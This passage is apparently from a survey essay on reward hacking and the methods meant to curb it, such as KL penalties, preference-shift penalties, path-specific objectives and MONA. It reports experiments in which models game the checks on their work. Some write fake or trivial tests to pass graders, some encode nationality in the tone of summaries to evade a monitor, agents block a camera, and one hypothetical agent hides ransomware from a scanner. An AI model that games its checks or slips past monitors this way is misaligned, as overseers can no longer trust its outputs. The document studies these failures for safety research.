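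Nobody could run this imitator as defined, because it has to search through all possible programs. Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate it was an open question. They suggest training several models and using the lowest probability any of them gives. They are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group includes every important possibility. Models trained on the same data could easily all miss the same possibility.

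The remedy also limits how good an agent can become. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to perform somewhat better than people but not as well as possible, because a plan that people would never have tried is equally far from the baseline whether it is good or bad.

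## What is lost when every deviation is penalised?

Suppose an agent can choose among three plans. The first is what people nearly always do, the second is new and good, and the third is a reward hack that scores as well as the second.

| Plan | Baseline probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New and good | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward hack | 0.01 | 1 | −10 |

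An agent that copies the baseline earns an average true reward of 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.40. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β reweights the baseline by exp(proxy reward/β). The two unusual plans start with the same probability and earn the same proxy reward, so they stay equally likely at every β. Changing β affects only how often the agent leaves the usual plan.

| β | Usual | New and good | Reward hack | True reward |
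|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 96.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 80.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 24.8% | 37.6% | 37.6% | −3.26 |

The agent can't do better than copying the baseline, whatever the strength of the penalty. Whenever it swaps the usual plan for an unusual one, it gets −4.5 on average instead of 0.5. Weakening the penalty would help only if the baseline chose the good plan more than 21 times as often as the hack.

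Now suppose the baseline never hacks and follows the usual plan 99 per cent of the time. The probability of a hack stays at zero, and the true reward is 0.51 at a β of 1, 0.80 at 0.1 and almost 1 at 0.05. A designer who keeps β at 1 to be safe gives up nearly half of the available reward and gets no protection, because there was no hack to prevent.

The designer can't tell from the proxy which of these situations they are in. At a β of 0.1, the average proxy reward is 0.88 when the baseline sometimes hacks and 0.80 when it never does, so training looks slightly better in the case where it ends in disaster. To keep beneficial shifts and stop the hacks, the designer needs information beyond the proxy and the distance from the baseline.

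### Safe shifts in what people like

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, have this problem. One trained to maximise engagement over months can score well by changing its users' tastes to make them easier to please. But tastes also change for good reasons, so a recommender that kept them fixed would be a poor one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that designers list some "safe shifts", meaning changes in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful. The recommender then receives a penalty for moving users in other ways. Let uₜ be the user's preferences at step t, sₜ the preferences they would have had under a safe shift, and xₜ the item they pick. Each is a list of numbers, one for each kind of content, and the user's engagement with an item is the product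 x · u. The distance from the safe shift is

*D = sum over steps t of the average of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ)*

Suppose a user's safe preferences are 0.8 for cookery and 0.6 for politics, but the recommender has changed the user's actual preferences to 0 for cookery and 1 for politics. Showing a purely political item now adds 0.4 to the distance, because its engagement is 1 and would have been 0.6 under the safe preferences. Showing a purely cookery item would subtract 0.8, because its engagement would be 0 instead of 0.8. The formula therefore depends on whether the user would enjoy the recommended items under the safe preferences, and not directly on how far the user's tastes have moved.

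The researchers used two safe shifts. The cruder one is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the natural preference shift, which ideally means how someone's tastes would develop if they knew about all the available content and chose freely among it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substituted a recommender that shows random items. They gave equal weight to engagement under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, which is the same as maximising ordinary engagement minus a third of the distance from each safe shift.

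The test used simulated users because real people's preferences can't be observed directly. All the users began with similar tastes and gradually adopted ones that the recommender made convenient. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows total scores per user. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next item, while a far-sighted one plans ahead.

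| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender moved nearly everyone to one spot, where they watched things their earlier selves would on balance have disliked. The penalty stopped most of this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent, a loss the researchers call slight. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. It shows that training can reduce these distances, but not that the users were better off.

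A real company would also have to estimate its users' preferences from their clicks. When the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of the users, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 on the sum, compared with 3.36 without a penalty. The learned model overestimated how well recommenders trained without a penalty would perform, but it correctly ranked them below the penalised ones.

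Carroll and colleagues admit that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies. Suppose a recommender introduces someone to astronomy, which they would never have found among random videos, and it becomes their greatest interest. Every astronomy video they then enjoy adds to the distance, just as the political videos did.

### Whose preferences should count

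Replacing natural shifts with another standard may not avoid this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight candidate standards and found faults in all of them. They model a person as having a reward function that can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each action.

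In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values. Each later one scores +100 by his new values, so the running total over three exposures goes from −100 to 0 to 100. If the designer adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

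| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores what they wanted before the AI changed them |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have been without the AI | gives up on helping them develop further |
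| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | the person now, with the future ignored | still favours clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | one set of values that somebody selects | somebody has to select it |
| Unambiguous improvement | every version of the person that could come about | often permits only inaction |

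The last objective resembles the floors under results in safe policy improvement, except that it sets a separate floor for each version of the person. If EU(π, θ) is the total reward that policy π brings as judged by values θ, the condition is

*EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every θ the person could come to hold*

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy improves on by one set of values without doing worse by another. This permits influence as long as no version of the person would object to the result. This rule suits a tutor whose pupils would all be glad to have learned to read. But any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than inaction by Bob's original values, so in his case only inaction passes.

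Carroll and colleagues also found that they could make the same influence look desirable by changing the story around an example while keeping its mathematics the same. So a formula that uses only the mathematical structure can't separate good influence from bad, much as a KL penalty can't separate the good plan from the hack. They tested the objectives on very small examples and assumed that the designer knows exactly how people's values change. Small examples can show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled these questions.

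### Ignoring one route to the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead let the agent change things but stop it from benefiting from certain kinds of change. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs.

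The designer draws a diagram of what causes what and cuts the arrows that lead from the agent's actions to the delicate part. The agent then chooses its action by a hypothetical reward:

*reward for action a = the reward that would follow from a if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action*

Say a recommender can show an outrage video or a documentary. The outrage video brings 3 clicks now and 4 more later, because it makes the viewer angrier. The documentary brings 4 clicks now and none later. Ordinary training favours the outrage video by 7 to 4. Under the path-specific objective, the designer calculates later clicks as if the viewer's opinions had developed by default. The outrage video then scores 3 and the documentary still scores 4. This objective does not penalise the documentary for being unusual, and would not penalise it if it happened to change the viewer's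 mind.

The same method could separate the good plan from the hack. Suppose the hack works by tampering with the program that computes the score, and would earn nothing without doing so. If the designer treats that program as delicate, the hack's proxy reward falls from 1 to 0, while the good plan's stays at 1. At a β of 0.1, the agent then follows the good plan 60 per cent of the time and almost never hacks, and its true reward rises from −3.26 to 0.80. But the designer has to know in advance that an agent could cheat through the scoring program.

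Farquhar and colleagues proved that their objective gives the agent no incentive to control the delicate part. The agent may still affect it by accident, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable. People's beliefs may be less stable than Farquhar and colleagues suppose, since Carroll and colleagues cite simulations from 2019 and 2020 in which recommenders that never reason about manipulation still influence users in systematically undesirable ways. The hypothetical reward is also hard to measure, because experiments generally can't reveal it beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a trustworthy causal model of the user.

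Carroll and colleagues' 2024 comparison groups this method with natural shifts and says that it can still lead to unwanted influence. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the two groups define an incentive differently. Farquhar's group says an agent has an incentive to influence someone only if the influence is a means to its reward, while Carroll's group requires only that every best policy changes how the person's values develop. Carroll's group adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. By his present values, the AI should encourage him, and his values then change as a by-product. The path-specific objective removes the motive to manipulate Derek, but it doesn't prevent this outcome.

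### A coding model that faked its tests

Programming tasks make the cost of a general penalty easier to measure, because researchers can check the true reward by running proper tests. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming exercises. The flawed grading program accepted a test function that the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error, so an empty function earned as much as a correct solution. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it included such a function and the solution was wrong.

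During training, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each request) cast the model as a programmer. The researchers compared training with no penalty, with an ordinary KL penalty, and with a method they call persona-preserving regularisation, which applies a KL penalty only to the answers the model gives when it has no special system prompt. They reason that a model's behaviour without instructions, its "default persona", influences its behaviour under every other prompt, so if training leaves the default persona alone, the model can learn under the programmer prompt without learning to cheat in general.

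| Training | Correct, programmer prompt | Hacks, programmer prompt | Correct, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 43.3% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% |
| KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Persona-preserving | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% |

Training without a penalty added 7.4 points of accuracy under the programmer prompt. The KL penalty removed the hacking but kept only 2.7 of those points, while the targeted penalty kept 6.2. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under all four prompts tested.

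These differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6.3 points without a penalty, 1.8 with the KL penalty and 3.8 with the targeted one. Under the default prompt, training without a penalty brought no gain, so there was none for a penalty to reduce. The main comparison also used only one KL strength (0.05), and a weaker penalty might have kept more of the gain. The effect on hacking is much clearer. A model trained without a penalty hacked 54 per cent of the time even when its prompt explicitly told it not to.

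Whether the KL penalty was worth using depends on how bad a faked pass is. Say a correct solution is worth 1, an honest failure 0 and a faked pass −c. The model trained without a penalty averages 0.454 − 0.498c, and the one trained with the KL penalty averages 0.407, so the penalty is better if c is above about 0.09. Most employers would surely set c higher than that, because somebody may use the broken program.

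The targeted penalty stopped the hacking under the programmer prompt, where it didn't apply, for reasons that aren't obvious. The researchers suggest that a model in reinforcement learning has to find a hack by chance before training can reinforce it, and that preserving the default persona makes this less likely. Their other experiments fit this explanation. When they taught Qwen3-4B to hack from examples, the targeted penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5 to 10.7 per cent, but hacking under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0 to 74.2 per cent. So the method may not help much with a hack that is easy to find or that already appears in the training examples.

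### Why recent training recipes drop the KL term

Several developers have stopped using the KL penalty when they train models to reason. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, in which it works through a problem and checks its work before answering. The baseline rarely writes this way, so the model must move far from it to learn how. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, leaves out the KL term for this reason. It also replaces the learned reward model, which the model being trained could exploit, with a rule that scores an answer to a mathematics problem 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 if it doesn't.

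The recipe still uses a method called clipping to limit how fast the model changes. At each update, the training algorithm stops rewarding any increase in a token's probability beyond a set percentage, usually 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 20 per cent more would exceed 1. Clipping thus holds back rare choices much more than common ones, and *DAPO* found that its model's answers soon became nearly identical. It raised the upper limit to 28 per cent so that the probabilities of rare tokens could rise faster.

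Clipping can keep training stable, but it doesn't keep the model near a trusted policy, because it compares the model with its previous version and not with the original baseline. Small steps can therefore add up to a large change. If a token's probability rose by the full amount allowed at every update, it would go from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 22 updates at the old limit and 16 at the new one.

In March 2025, the full recipe raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50 per cent. In its breakdown of this gain, the team credits other changes, such as leaving out problems the model always or never solves, and does not list dropping the KL term. So the result shows that a model can train well without the penalty, but not how much the penalty would have lowered its score.

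*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. The developers of Kimi kept it to make training more stable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a strength of just 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty that weak would hardly restrain reward hacking, because at the theoretical optimum one extra point of proxy reward would multiply an answer's odds by e^10,000.

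*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason to keep the penalty, and argues for seeing it mainly as a way to choose a target distribution. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. A weak KL penalty breaks the tie. The best policy is then close to the baseline with its wrong answers removed, so the correct answers keep their original proportions. This preserves useful variety when the reward is right, but it also preserves hacks when the reward is wrong, as in the three-plan example, where the good plan and the hack stayed equally likely.

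Ackermann and colleagues suggest a replacement for the KL penalty that doesn't depend on a baseline. They argue that hacks often lie on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer, such as some odd formatting, changes its score a great deal. True quality usually changes more gradually. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore penalises steepness:

*training objective = average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²*

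The gradient shows how quickly the average proxy reward would change if the model's parameters changed slightly, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, the penalty lengthened each update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, but this hardly matters because generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold for language models, and the method would not help with a hack on a broad, flat part of the proxy reward.

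The researchers also tested a compromise called reference resets, in which the developer regularly replaces the baseline with the current model. In theory, this slowly removes the protection. Ten rounds at a β of 1 have the same best policy as one round at 0.1, which would take the true reward from 0.34 to −3.26 in the three-plan example. But when the researchers trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, resets worked better than any fixed penalty strength they tried. They attribute this to the later part of each round, when the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate about the answers the model was giving.

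### When a penalty raises performance

As with the cleaning robot, a penalty can raise true performance, which makes the alignment tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from 2024, argues the same for safety methods in general. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots both less harmful and more useful, so even companies with little interest in safety adopted it. In a survey described in the post, about 65 per cent of more than a hundred alignment researchers disagreed that safety work and capabilities work were mutually exclusive.

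Ackermann and colleagues tested deviation penalties more directly. They trained two small models on school-level mathematics problems and scored the answers either by a rule or with another language model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model actually solved.

| Model and reward | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
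| Smaller model, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Larger model, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Smaller model, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Larger model, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by 7.9 points and barely affected the larger one's. With the judge, the penalty improved performance. Without it, models learned to confuse the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than before training. The penalty prevented most of this and left the larger model 53.6 points better off. These models are tiny by current standards, and only the smaller one had repeated runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

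This pattern supports dropping the KL term when a rule can check the answer reliably, and keeping some safeguard when another model grades it. But a rule can also have gaps, as with the LeetCode grader, an ordinary program that the model exploited in half of its answers. Even with a sound rule, learning can be uneven. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent.

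Commenters on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that the result depends on the comparison. One pointed out that human feedback usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model might be more capable still, so rewarding harmlessness could reduce capability in a way the combined figure doesn't show. Another noted that safety work may improve AI systems on average while a safe system remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

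The first objection applies to deviation penalties as well. Under the judge, the larger model scored 53.6 points higher with the KL penalty than with no penalty, but 12.3 points lower than with gradient regularisation. In the three-plan example, an agent that copies the baseline does 3.66 points better than one trained with a weak penalty, but 0.60 worse than one that always follows the good plan. To gain that 0.60, somebody has to recognise which plan is good without relying on the proxy reward or on how often people have chosen it before.

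## How does people's ability to predict consequences limit what a learner can achieve?

An overseer can sometimes recognise a good plan that nobody has tried by working out where it is likely to lead. Foresight approval turns this judgement into a reward. Suppose the overseer in the three-plan example forecasts a value of 1 for the new plan, and 0 for the hack because nothing about it looks useful. An agent trained on these forecasts follows the new plan, however rarely people have chosen it. But if the overseer can't see why the new plan would work and forecasts only 0.3, the agent keeps to the usual plan, worth 0.5. The overseer's foresight then limits the agent, rather than people's habits.

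### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay, describes an agent with an overseer named Hugh. The agent estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano accepts that this limits the agent. It acts only on what looks good both to itself and to Hugh, so its decisions can't exceed the abilities of the weaker of the two. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. The agent can still be useful, because Hugh seldom has to actually rate anything. The agent predicts what he would conclude after hours of thought, so one Hugh can oversee many agents, each deciding faster than he could. Hugh can also judge very small decisions, such as which line of play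 a chess program should examine next, and the program as a whole may then play better than he does.

The agent's choice also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose the agent could drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it expects Hugh to know whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for waiting, so the agent drives. Christiano proposes making the ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. If needless waiting does so little harm that Hugh rates waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, the agent waits.

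Christiano expected such agents to fail gently. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, the agent works carelessly, and somebody soon notices. An agent pursuing a badly specified goal, by contrast, has a reason to conceal the mistake. In a later essay on Arbital, he grouped approval-directed agents with imitators and agents that learn users' short-term preferences, and called them all "act-based".

### One step at a time

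Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method for language models and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state sᵢ learns to pick the action a that maximises

*r(sᵢ, a) + expected total of [ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]*

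where r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. A MONA agent learns to pick the action that maximises

*rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)*

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's foresight approval, which replaces all later rewards in the sum. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns each step because the overseer thought the step promising, never because of the rewards that later followed.

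The method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which two or more steps earn undeserved reward together but not separately. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit the fact that it is off. Disabling the sensor leads to reward only through the later step, and a MONA agent never receives credit for an action's later reward.

The MONA paper states this as a theorem about control incentives. As in the 2022 work on path-specific objectives, an agent has a control incentive over something only if influencing it is a means to reward. An ordinary agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval of its present action. The paper regards an earlier content recommendation example as a special case of MONA.

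Training can therefore discourage a trick that the overseer never thought of. Suppose a company trains an agent to make money with a computer, and the agent starts sending out ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the company penalises the agent. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the profit from the attack still rewards the compression. Under MONA, the profit doesn't count, and an overseer has no reason to prefer compressed code.

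Under MONA, the agent can still gain by making a single action look better than it is, for example by flattering a user or misleading the person who rates it. It may also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good, and then exploit the result. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so a model that acquired some aim in earlier training may pursue a multi-step hack that MONA did not reward.

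### Perfect, expert and mistaken foresight

How well a MONA agent can do depends on how good the overseer's approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove two limit results. In the first, the overseer has perfect foresight. Let v\*(s) be the most reward any policy could collect from state s onwards. If the approval of each action equals the expected v\* of the state it leads to, discounted by one step, the agent's policy is optimal. This is because the agent then maximises the immediate reward plus the most discounted reward it can expect afterwards, which is what an optimal policy does at every step.

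But v\* adds up the specified reward, which may be a poor proxy for what people value. If it is, an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly would recommend actions that exploit the flaw. The result is reassuring only if the overseer can foresee what people value and the immediate reward also measures it.

In the second result, the approval for an action equals the total reward an expert would collect by taking over after it. The agent then does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so the agent's choice is never worse by this measure. The policy improvement theorem extends this from single choices to the whole policy.

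Suppose an expert makes ten decisions worth a point each and gets one in ten wrong, for an average score of 9. An imitator copies the mistakes and also averages 9. An agent trained on the expert's value estimates makes every choice correctly and scores 10. To train this agent, the expert only has to be able to judge which action is best, even if they don't reliably perform it.

With this kind of approval, the agent can improve on the expert by at most one step at each decision. Suppose a delivery driver is the expert and reaches a crossroads. The main road leads to a total of 6. The side road leads to a gate that looks locked, where the driver always turns back for a total of 4, though pushing the gate open would give 10. The approval is 6 for the main road and 4 for the side road, so the agent takes the main road. If the agent started at the gate, it would push, because pushing is worth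 10 there and turning back only 4. The agent can therefore learn one unusual step, but not a pair of unusual steps whose first looks bad unless the second follows, which rules out multi-step hacks and also some excellent plans.

Real overseers make mistakes about value. A standard result in reinforcement learning theory, which the MONA paper doesn't use, shows how much these can cost. Suppose the overseer's estimate of v\* is wrong by at most ε in any state, and the agent always takes the action that looks best according to it. At one decision, the overseer may overrate the state that a bad action leads to by ε and underrate the state that the best action leads to by ε. The agent can then lose up to 2ε, discounted by one step to 2γε. The same may happen at every later decision, so the total loss is at most

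*2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε / (1 − γ)*

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.5, the limit on the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 9. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 10. The agent could therefore lose up to nine-tenths of the achievable reward even if the overseer's estimates are never wrong by more than 5 per cent of that total. With ε at 0.05, the loss is at most 0.9. Longer tasks need more accurate foresight. With γ at 0.99 and ε still at 0.5, the limit on the loss is 99 out of a possible 100.

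The bound describes the worst-case pattern of errors. An overseer who overrates every state by 0.5 does not hurt the agent's performance, because the agent only compares actions. Still, a small average error is a weak guarantee over a long task, because performance depends on whether the errors change which action looks best.

### Writing tests, then passing them

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in three small settings, each built so that ordinary training would produce a multi-step hack. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a Python problem, then wrote a program to solve it. A second model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on validity and correctness, but was not asked to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the first model's tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers used 649 problems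 for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now long out of date. It already solved such problems well, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They admit that this probably affected how the model explored.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was cheating consistently. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Even on this easy problem, cheating raised the score by 0.016 points, because leaving out the sorting command made the program eight characters shorter. Later in training, the ordinary model wrote programs that always returned one fixed value. It ended with a higher measured reward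 than the MONA model but did worse on separate, carefully written tests.

Suppose thorough tests score 1 and trivial ones 0.95, and the program will pass 80 per cent of thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. The researchers gave test-writing a weight of 0.1. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, giving 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.095 + 1 = 1.095 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the test-writing reward, which is 0.1 for thorough tests and 0.095 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

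That depends on the trivial tests scoring at least slightly lower. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA and had earlier co-written the critique of impact penalties, why the scoring model would mark down a trivial test that was correct. Lindner thought the model probably had some bias towards fuller tests, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner expected such a version would still avoid the hack, because the reward would not favour trivial tests, but Filan pointed out that trivial tests are the easiest to write.

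MONA also did not stop the model from cheating within the second step. The model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected output for each test, and the length penalty was partly meant to prevent this.

### A secret in the summary

In the second setting, the same kind of model judged invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. Another model read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

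The ordinary model scored above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor, which should have been impossible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, so it must have been passing on the nationality through the summary. It did this through tone, presenting one Welsh teacher's expenses as leaving her in a good position but calling for "careful consideration" for an English teacher with identical finances. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score. The researchers trained each kind of model five times.

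The penalty for mentioning nationality seems to have had little to do with this. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. The most likely reason is that the original model already tended not to mention nationality. The short applications also made the task easier for MONA. Nothing in the first reward encouraged the model to write useful summaries, but it could simply repeat most of the facts, as Lindner noted.

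### Blocking the camera

The third setting was a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode as soon as it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both into the hole. If pushing in one box took 6 steps and blocking the camera to push in both took 15, the agent would score 0.94 for the first and 1.85 for the second. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and their hidden score subtracted a point for the second box.

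The researchers simulated an overseer by computing the best policy for the hidden score and using its value estimates as approval. Pushing a box in front of the camera carries a penalty of 0.01 and does not speed up the delivery of a single box, so a MONA agent has no incentive to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the data the DeepMind team released for neural-network agents.

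| Training | Cheated | Did as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These are the original team's results and not an independent repetition.

On the same board, the researchers varied the quality of foresight by adding random errors to the approval, and they also changed the number of steps over which the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step did what the designers intended, while one with a long horizon blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the single-step agent often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this because the agent could then work out part of the route for itself, and even with large errors some horizon gave good performance without cheating. However, finding that horizon requires a way to recognise the cheat, which a designer may not have.

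With no approval at all, agents also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval, so bad foresight can be worse than none. In another test, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. The method therefore changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and doesn't merely steer an agent away from discovering the hack.

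All three settings favour MONA in one respect, because the researchers chose them to have a badly flawed reward. In the coding task, this flaw made the alignment tax negative, since the MONA model solved more problems. Where the reward is sound, the same restriction could only limit what the agent achieves. The team also reports a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to show that they valued the item highly, but they settled on honest competition under both methods.

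### Why simulated outcomes brought the hacking back

An overseer could try to improve the approval by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan decisions. They had a frozen copy of the model make each decision from the agent's summary, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. Because the copy didn't learn, the agent couldn't develop a code with it. The agent still learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone.

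The frozen copy's existing sensitivity to tone was enough to cause the problem. Suppose it accepts an application half the time after a neutral summary and 90 per cent of the time after a warm one. If accepting is the correct decision, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the neutral summary and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the warm one. The warm summary therefore gets far more approval, although nobody judged it to be better. The simulated outcome passed the flaw in the final reward back to the first step, where the agent could exploit it by looking only one step ahead.

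Agents under ordinary training seem to have started with the same trick. The researchers compared each agent's loan decisions with those of a frozen model reading the same summaries. Early in training, the agent did little better than the frozen model, so its summaries relied on reading habits the two shared. Later it did much better, as it learned to write and read the hidden signal together.

### A scale from caution to ordinary training

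Approval can therefore depend on real outcomes to varying degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | What the agent can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | steps that would help the overseer | misses plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
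| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | steps whose use the overseer can see | an action can look better than it is |
| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team, makes the forecast | steps the predictor can see the use of | the predictor may foresee a high score and not report that it comes from a hack |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | steps that lead the overseer to a high score | the agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
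| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | almost anything that scores well there | any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality | whatever ordinary training can | every multi-step hack |

Under the first method, an overseer who can't complete a plan can't approve of its beginning. The second method is less restrictive, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised. Lindner, for example, often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it excellent, though he wouldn't have come up with it himself. He therefore expects feedback like his to produce an agent better at research than he is. The researchers think the second method will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments.

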